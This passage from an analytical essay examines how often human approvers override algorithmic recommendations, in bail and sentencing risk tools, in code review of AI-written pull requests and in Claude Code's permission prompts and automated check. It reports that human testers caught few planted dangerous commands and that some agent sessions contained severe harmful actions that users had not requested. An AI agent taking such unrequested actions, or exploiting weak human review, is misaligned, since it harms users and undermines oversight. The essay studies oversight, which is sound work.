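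Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) reported that there was "virtually no evidence" on how such tools affected jail numbers, crime or racial disparities. Advocates had mostly estimated the effects by assuming that judges would follow the recommendations. According to a report that Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac wrote for the American Constitution Society (2018), the share of defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. The actual rise was smaller than the 13-point change in bail decisions, presumably because some defendants who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and gone free anyway.

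Kentucky is close to a case of authority drift in reverse. The law moved some real authority from judges to the tool, and judges gradually took it back without any change in the law.

Albright used the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. Kentucky's judges could already ask for the risk level before June 2011, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80 per cent of cases, so the recommendation was the main new element. It applied only to low- and moderate-risk defendants, which allowed high-risk defendants to serve as a comparison group. Across about 131,000 cases, the law made lenient bail decisions roughly 50 per cent more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the scores, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per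 cent.

The most persuasive evidence comes from people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added no information, yet lenient decisions for this group rose by about 15 percentage points.

These findings are compatible with Stevenson's. If lenient decisions rose by 50 per cent from about a third of cases, they reached about half, far below the 90 per cent for which the law recommended leniency. Albright's data also end in June 2013, too early to show how much of the effect remained in 2016.

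In slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright reports that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Defendants with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to a judge, so the gap does not by itself prove bias. But it does show that two groups may be treated unequally even when the recommendations treat them alike.

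Some courts have responded more to risk scores. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared defendants booked just before and just after a Texas county adopted a score. Adoption increased release without financial conditions and reduced pretrial detention, mainly among poor defendants. Violent reoffending did not increase, but there were some signs that non-violent reoffending rose slightly.

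### People on either side of a cut-off

Judges detain high scorers more often than low scorers, but this doesn't show that the score influenced them, because people with high scores tend to have longer criminal records, which judges would notice anyway. To isolate the score's influence, the economist Bo Cowgill studied bail decisions in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw COMPAS scores. He compared defendants who scored just above and just below the cutoffs between risk labels, such as low and medium.

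A tool might label scores of 14 or more "high risk". Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but the judge sees different labels. If 40 per cent of those with 13 points stay in jail and 50 per cent of those with 14 do, and one more point normally adds only 1 percentage point, the label accounts for the other 9. This comparison is called a *regression discontinuity* design. It works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off and officials do not adjust scores to land on one side of it. Other things changed at Kentucky's cut-off, so Albright measured the jump before and after the law and took the difference.

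Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied sentencing in Virginia. In the early 2000s the state added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for non-violent offenders, to divert low-risk offenders from prison or jail. Offenders who narrowly qualified for a recommendation of diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion.

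A comparison at the cut-off measures only the effect on people near it. To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after Virginia adopted the score. Judges had given low scorers less prison time and high scorers more, leaving the total unchanged. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time.

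Judges' treatment of young people helps to explain the result. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants get high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. The adoption of the score therefore hurt young defendants much less than full obedience would have:

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
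|---|---|---|
| Probability of prison or jail | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Misunderstanding the risk does not fully explain these judges' decisions, because they were also pursuing an aim that the score left out. But their discretion did not always favour the vulnerable, as judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. In the courts that responded most to the tool, racial disparities in sentencing increased.

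### A randomised trial in Dane County

The clearest measurement of a score's influence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance decided whether the judge at a bail hearing saw the PSA's output. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every defendant, so they could also see how often judges agreed with recommendations they had never seen. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report the number of decisions of each kind, which gives these rates:

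| Per cent of cases | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9 | 75.5 |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43 | 52 |
| Judge set cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15 | 11 |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25 | 26 |

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation followed it 75.5 per cent of the time, and judges who had not seen it made the same choice 69.9 per cent of the time. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, so most of the agreement cannot be attributed to the PSA's influence. Showing it also left the total amount of cash bail almost unchanged. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, an earlier analysis published by Kosuke Imai and colleagues in 2020, also found little overall effect, but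 it found tentative signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

The trial also tested whether the PSA made judges more accurate. This is difficult because nobody can observe how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved without that condition. Random assignment gets around the problem. If two groups of 100 defendants are formed at random, the number in each who would behave well if released on a signed promise, *G*, is unknown but should be about the same in both.

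- Without the PSA, judges release 60 defendants who behave well and 15 who do not. They have set needless bail for *G* − 60 people, so their mistakes total (*G* − 60) + 15 = *G* − 45.
- With the PSA, judges release 62 who behave well and 16 who do not. Their mistakes total (*G* − 62) + 16 = *G* − 46.

The second group of judges made one fewer mistake, whatever the value of *G*. In the real trial, seeing the PSA did not significantly change how often judges made mistakes. Following the PSA automatically would have tended to produce more mistakes than the judges made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model would also have made worse decisions than the judges, though the model tested was from 2024 or earlier.

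This comparison depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Imai and colleagues' analysis suggests that the PSA's recommendations are unnecessarily harsh unless a county gives enough weight to avoiding missed court dates and new crimes. The problem may therefore be the county's choice of cut-offs rather than the scores. *Triage Score* (2026) uses another randomised trial of the PSA to look for better ways to turn the PSA's predictions into recommendations.

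*Man and Machine* (2026), a review covering pretrial and sentencing tools, concludes that these tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on judges' decisions. It also finds large gaps in what researchers know about how responses vary by judge and working conditions.

### Blame for a lenient mistake

Judges' mistaken releases are more visible than their mistaken detentions. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the case may be on the evening news, but nobody can find out whether a person she detained would have behaved well. Albright argues that recommendations affect judges by changing how much of the blame they expect to bear.

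In Albright's model, a judge cares about the cost to her reputation. She sets money bail if

*p*ₘ*c*ₘ > *p*ₐ*c*ₐ

where *p*ₘ is the chance of misconduct if she is lenient, *c*ₘ is the blame she would face for it, *p*ₐ is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *c*ₐ is the cost to her of that detention. Suppose *p*ₐ is 0.5, *c*ₐ is 1 and *c*ₘ is 5. She then sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 10 per cent. If the state recommends leniency and so takes half the blame, *c*ₘ falls to 2.5 and her threshold rises to 20 per cent. Everyone between 10 and 20 per cent now goes free without money bail, although the judge's opinion of their risk has not changed.

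This would explain why Kentucky's recommendation influenced judges who already knew the scores. The data show that the recommendation did more than inform them, but do not prove that blame was the reason. Judges may also have seen the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or found agreeing easier than giving a reason for disagreeing.

Stevenson and Doleac found another pattern that fits the blame explanation. Virginia introduced a risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk, and the score could only raise the recommended range. Yet sentences for sex offenders became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" if the person reoffended, though they also consider that the score may have made judges see sex offenders as less dangerous.

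A judge who ignores a recommendation to detain has more to answer for if something goes wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the election had increased the algorithm's influence without making decisions noticeably better.

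In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges who used scores selectively to manage heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who cites the score only when it supports the decision she wanted still has real authority, even if her written reasons make the score look decisive.

### Where officials seldom depart from the score

Agreement is much higher for two Spanish systems. Police use one of them, VioGén, to assess the risk that a woman will face further violence from a partner or former partner. After she reports abuse, an officer answers a set of questions and the system assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection she receives. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. In 2022 an audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the level the system assigned in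 about 95 per cent of cases.

RisCanvi estimates risks such as reoffending among prisoners in Catalonia, and officials use it in decisions such as parole. Prison staff can change its result, but Spanish press reports in 2021 said they disagreed with it in 3.2 per cent of cases.

| System | Who approves | Departures from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city, pretrial | Judges | 18% |
| Dane County, when judges saw the PSA | Judges | 24.5% |
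| VioGén | Police officers | About 5% |
| RisCanvi | Prison staff | 3.2% |

The effort of overriding probably explains part of the difference. VioGén's risk level takes effect unless the officer changes it, and raising it commits the police to more protection. A Kentucky judge could override a score just by saying "flight risk" over the phone. Workload also gives officers and prison staff a reason to leave a result unchanged, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because American bail judges also decide cases in minutes.

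Officials also differ in how easily they can be blamed. A prison official who lowers a high score can be held personally responsible for a release that the system advised against. A police officer who leaves a low VioGén level in place can at least cite the official procedure if the woman is attacked again. Judges can be blamed too, as the election study shows, but the law gives them the decision and they are trained to treat it as theirs. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other, and the systems also differ in purpose, accuracy and legal setting.

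Some of the agreement in Spain may come from officers shaping the score rather than deferring to it. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger may answer VioGén's questions accordingly and then have no reason to change the result. To tell how much of the agreement is deference, researchers would need to know what officials would have decided without seeing the score, information that researchers had in Dane County.

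Some evidence suggests that officials outside the courts respond to the recommendation itself. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains immigrants. The agency's release rates fell by half after its tool stopped recommending release, although the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time. Sentencing guidelines offer another test, because officials sometimes miscalculated the range that the state's rules recommended. Albright reports that a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl found that these mistakes changed the sentences judges gave.

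### Whether overrides improve decisions

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. The tool still influenced them, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where its advice changed from release to detention. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges to see whether the overrides helped.

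A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues separated that preference from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them commit misconduct, so her misconduct rate is 17.5 per cent. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 cases, the algorithm's rate is 15 per cent, and the judge's departures from its ranking have increased misconduct.

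Some of those 80 low-scoring defendants will have been in jail, so researchers have to estimate how they would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Angelova and colleagues used the misconduct rates of defendants released by more lenient judges to estimate the rates for those detained by stricter judges.

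On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

These shares depend on the estimates for people who stayed in jail. If the analysis did not use the random assignment of judges, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several other estimation methods, which makes the main finding more credible.

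The finding does not necessarily conflict with the Dane County trial, where following the algorithm automatically would have been worse than leaving decisions to judges, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants, using each judge's own release rate as the cut-off. The Dane County test included the county's cut-off, which was harsher than the judges' practice. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still lead to worse decisions if its cut-off is worse. The studies also concerned different tools and courts.

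Critics object that predicting misconduct is only part of a judge's job. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy is already a value judgement. Virginia's judges would have looked like poor forecasters if assessed only on reoffending, because they were deliberately lenient with young people. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) suggest that the judges' systematic departures reflected other objectives. Even under ideal conditions, the Virginia data explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, though the scores could still sort many people by risk.

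This objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail. The law in the mid-Atlantic city required bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crime or weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost. There may still be good reasons for a person to keep the power to override. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) mentions errors in the data, unusual facts that a rule cannot capture, and the view that human judgement is more legitimate.

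The economist Ashesh Rambachan made a more cautious estimate of judges' errors using 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City. He found that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News. Courthouse News infers that algorithms would be 20 per cent more accurate, but this does not follow because the figure is a share of judges, not of decisions. Rambachan warned that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the justice system's goals.

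The judges who beat the algorithm in the mid-Atlantic city overrode it about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendants. The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the judges who beat the algorithm gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after a defendant in another of their cases had been arrested for a serious violent crime. They were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had been judges for about the same length of time. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford bail.

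## Code review and approval of coding agents

A programmer can read every line of an AI system's code and run it before accepting it, whereas a bail judge cannot test a risk score on the defendant before ruling. Software should therefore be one of the easier settings in which to keep real authority over an AI's proposals.

Most software teams already have an approval step, called *code review*. A programmer who wants to alter a shared program submits a *pull request*, which shows the lines to add and remove. A colleague reads it, asks for corrections if necessary and approves it. Someone then *merges* the change, making it part of the program. AI systems now take part in three arrangements, each of which gives the person something different to approve:

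| Arrangement | What the AI proposes | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI comments on a person's code | A list of problems | Which problems to raise with the author |
| AI writes the code | A finished change | Whether to merge it |
| AI agent at work | One action, such as running a command | Whether the agent may take it |

### AI comments on a person's code

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI-written review helps a human reviewer. Twenty-nine developers, nearly all working professionals, reviewed short programs containing flaws the researchers had planted. The developers started a third of the 72 reviews without an existing review, a third with a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a third with a review that listed every planted flaw. The researchers had written this last kind of review themselves but presented it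 as automatic.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded flaws found | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent, mean | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence out of 5, mean | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89 per cent of the problems that ChatGPT raised and commented mostly on the lines it had flagged. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were minor. The AI reviews did not save time, because developers had to read the comments and check them against the code. The differences in time and confidence were small enough to be due to chance.

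ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 per cent of the seeded flaws on average, and developers working alone found about half. If they had found flaws independently of each other, their combined total would have been 1 − (0.58 × 0.5), or 71 per cent. Some overlap is inevitable because some flaws are easy for anyone to find, but developers who started with ChatGPT's list found no more of the seeded flaws than those who worked alone. They added four or five problems of their own, but hardly any were seeded flaws. One serious bug that ChatGPT missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

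The developers could still reject any comment, but ChatGPT's comments largely determined where they looked. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed moderate effects, and the programs were much smaller than most commercial software. A current model would probably list more of the flaws. The developers who received a complete list rightly accepted almost all of it, but their reviews took no less time.

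### A company that trebled its output

AI now writes most of the code at some leading developers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90 per cent by October. The handover extends beyond code, since Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

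*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the company's own labels attributed about 90 per cent of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

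The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while silent approvals stayed at about half. Applying those shares to the growth in volume shows what happened to every 100 pull requests' worth of work:

| | Pull requests at the start | Pull requests at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
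| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 155 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, which suggests that they had not lost interest. But the median reviewer still made only about three commented reviews a month, and most of the additional work was approved without comment or received no human review. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that overload will have this effect.

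Automated reviews filled part of the gap, as the share of pull requests receiving one rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, which looks like open delegation, unlike a silent approval from an overloaded colleague.

The effect on quality is uncertain. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, although those labelled as AI-written were about 56 per cent larger than the others. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects and any gradual loss of maintainability. Reviewers still scrutinised AI-labelled pull requests, which drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the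 same month. The company had given its engineers unlimited AI tools and a public target, so its experience may be more extreme than most.

### Agents' pull requests in public projects

Most other research on AI-written changes uses *AIDev* (2026), a collection of 932,791 GitHub pull requests by coding agents. Researchers usually analyse a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of these, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), so any average over the subset mostly reflects that one agent. The subset covers roughly the first seven months of 2025, before the current generation of models.

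Maintainers rejected many of the changes that coding agents proposed. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) examined closed pull requests on which somebody other than the creator had commented. Projects accepted 61.6 per cent of these pull requests from Devin, 68.0 per cent from GitHub Copilot and 74.5 per cent from Cursor. These figures imply override rates of 25 to 38 per cent, far above the 5 per cent or less for the Spanish risk scores.

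However, a pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding anything wrong with it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study by Ehsani and colleagues, who read rejected agent pull requests and classified the reasons for rejection. Most were duplicates, had failed an automatic test or build, or had been abandoned by reviewers. Larger changes were also less likely to be merged.

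*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that projects merged 9.6 per cent of agent pull requests within two minutes and without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9 per cent of human ones. Only 7 of 316 projects had a stated policy on agent contributions.

The most striking figure comes from Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, who found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agent pull requests. But many of those came from projects where the researchers had no human pull requests for comparison. In projects that had both kinds, their counts give these shares:

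| Per cent of pull requests | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Review by AI only | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| At least one human reviewer | 30.1 | 30.8 |

People were about as likely to review an agent's change as a colleague's, and usually didn't review either. Their comments differed more. About 26 per cent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2 per cent of those on colleagues' changes. Duma and colleagues treat these instructions as steering, separate from evaluation, but someone who tells an agent to fix a line has often already evaluated it.

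A change with no recorded review may still have been checked, because the developer who asked the agent for it may have read it carefully before submitting it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests, whereas 21.5 per cent of human ones lacked an independent reviewer. Agents' changes seem to get more independent review than human ones if the developer counts as a reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. Counting her as the approver also weakens the safeguard that Fama and Jensen described, because the person who started the work then judges the result.

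Studies of speed and discussion are similarly hard to reconcile. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than human ones, but that for four out of five agents they also drew more comments. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found less discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of human review. Some agents' changes are evidently merged quickly and others discussed at length, so an average is a poor guide to how any particular team behaves.

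Reviewers may decide differently when they know an agent wrote the code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at code that configures servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4 per cent of agents' changes when the agent's role was not disclosed and 76.3 per cent when it was, compared with about 79 per cent of human changes. Disclosure may not be the cause of the difference, because people who disclose their use of an agent may differ in other ways from those who don't. The paper's three estimates for undisclosed agents range from 8.5 percentage points above the human rate to 4.0 below it, so whether undisclosed agents do better or worse than humans depends on the method used to compare them.

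### Whether reviewers relax with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of authority drift in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. The study divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Most of the other reviews contained only comments, so the low approval rate does not mean that reviewers rejected most changes.

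Comparing each reviewer's first tenth of reviews with the last tenth gives a larger difference:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu, Jia and colleagues offer some evidence against the alternative explanation that the agents improved. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and pull requests did not get smaller. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone. But the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code. Experienced reviewers might also have learned which tasks to give an agent, and so have been approving better proposals.

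Yu, Jia and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that someone who had rationally come to trust the agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely. This is the weakest step in their argument, because habituation and rational trust both predict fewer comments. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a rational approver checks less when proposals improve, and better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

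A follow-up study of the same reviewers somewhat weakens the case for habituation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but found that the comments reviewers still wrote did not become vaguer, more repetitive or less likely to ask for something specific.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found the opposite trend. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written pull requests, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. Both trends could be real, because a project can review more of its agents' changes while each reviewer looks less closely. The periods studied also barely overlap, and projects may have become more careful after the early enthusiasm.

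*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment, tested how an AI label affects code review. Participants reviewed four short files with planted faults, in which some sections were labelled as written by a fictional AI tool. They scrutinised the labelled code as closely as the same code without a label and spent longer on it. Labelling code as AI-written apparently does not make programmers less careful, at least in a short session, but the experiment could not show whether this holds after hundreds of pull requests.

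Some researchers think that less human review would be an improvement. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can now achieve every stated goal of review faster and at greater scale, so teams should reserve people for long-lived design decisions, security-critical code and changes whose requirements no agent has seen. The share of reversals stayed stable at He and colleagues' company, which gives this argument some support. However, automated checks work best when code has a testable fault, and in Anthropic's trial with analysts, the coding agent mostly influenced choices between sound methods. A team that keeps people only for exceptional changes also needs a reliable way to recognise them.

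None of these pull request studies planted flaws in agents' code under normal working conditions, so they don't measure what share of flaws reviewers catch. The best available figure comes from a different kind of approval.

### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the tendency to tune out these requests "approval fatigue". A user who clicks through a permission prompt lets the agent's command run, unlike a doctor who clicks past an alert and keeps her own order in place.

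On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most permission prompts by default on several subscription plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97 per cent of these prompts but rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. The high approval rate for prompts could be entirely reasonable, because they mostly concern routine commands and can arrive by the dozen in the middle of a task, whereas a plan is a single decision about what the user wants.

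Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether users would notice a bad request. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands.

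The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which allows a full breakdown:

| Dangerous commands | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a human and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. The human approval would have added only about half a percentage point to what the automated check stopped on its own, while interrupting the user at every step.

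Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. They may not have read the prompts, or may have read them without recognising the danger.

As with medical alerts, counting rejections does not show whether people reject the right things. Suppose ten of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A user who rejects 3 per cent of the 10,000 makes 300 rejections, but at the testers' catch rate only one or two would stop a dangerous command. The other 298 or so might reflect a preference for a different approach, and a manager who saw the 300 rejections would have little reason to suspect that eight or nine dangerous commands had gone through.

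Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which it published to support a change to its own product. It says that business customers who adopt the automated check produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. The testers also had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files were at stake. The comparison covered only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the automated check blocks harmless ones, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic's check is clearly more selective than that, since one customer reported a blocked action in about 10 per cent of sessions.

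Even if the testers were three times as careless as real users, real users would catch only about 41 per cent of dangerous commands. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that people are poor at this task, although the exact gap is uncertain. Simon Willison, a programmer who comments on AI tools, accepted that constantly asking for confirmation does not make people act safely, but pointed out that the automated check still missed 11 per cent of the commands.

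Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own settings, the two groups may have been doing different work.

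Many users had already stopped approving actions individually. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. For these people, the automated check provides a check where there was none. The transfer of authority is also open, because users can see and change the setting. But new sessions on the affected plans use the automated check by default, so many people will delegate these decisions by leaving the setting alone.

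Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, despite the 13.6 per cent catch rate. The experiment measured testers clicking through dozens of prompts. It did not test people who review two important actions a day, which is a different situation.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published six months before the new default, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action automatically approved in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

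Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, but not necessarily less. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user changes from a gate into a switch. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context (32 per cent of cases), which suggests that many were following the work.

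The interruption rate is weaker evidence than it looks. A user who approves each action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Turns may also last longer when the agent does not have to wait for permission. If the average turn doubled from one minute to two while the share of turns interrupted rose from 5 to 9 per cent, interruptions per 100 minutes would fall from 5 to 4.5. In addition, 17 per cent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without checking the work.

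The comparison between new and experienced users is also imperfect because people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that its default settings pushed new users towards approving every action. Software is unusually easy to test, so the same habits could be riskier in law or medicine.

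People may also choose which work to supervise closely. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer, Kai, describes running three or four sessions at once with the automated check and looking in when necessary. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he goes back to approving each action. Kai is only one customer, and Anthropic selected him, but his approach is sensible because it saves his attention for work where an error would affect other people. However, he can interrupt an action in the other sessions only if he happens to notice it.

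Anthropic's later experiment provides the strongest support for its interpretation. If users who approve every action catch only about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little protection by stopping, and even occasional monitoring could be an improvement. That depends on whether they interrupt in time. Nobody has tested this by placing a dangerous action in a session that an experienced user has left to run.

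## Measuring who actually decides

Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and two loan officers each review all 1,000. Both approve 970 and reject 30. The first officer rejects only wrong recommendations. The second chooses her 30 rejections at random, and because 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, she catches 1.5 wrong ones on average.

| | First officer | Second officer |
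|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 30 | 1.5 |
| Right recommendations refused | 0 | 28.5 |
| Bad decisions after review | 20 | 77 |

Without review, the bank would have made 50 bad decisions. The first officer cut that to 20 and the second raised it to 77, but a manager who saw only their approval rates could not tell the two officers apart.

An override rate is slightly more useful when compared with the AI's known error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, holds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. The comparison also sets an upper limit on the share of errors a reviewer has caught. An officer who rejects 3 per cent of recommendations when 5 per cent are wrong has stopped at most three-fifths of the errors, and she may have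 stopped none.

### Review time, edits and people's own accounts

Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. Cigna's doctors could not have read a claim in 1.2 seconds, but an officer who keeps a file open for ten minutes may have spent nine of them on another call. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. This comparison can show that there was too little time for proper review, but it can't confirm that proper review took place.

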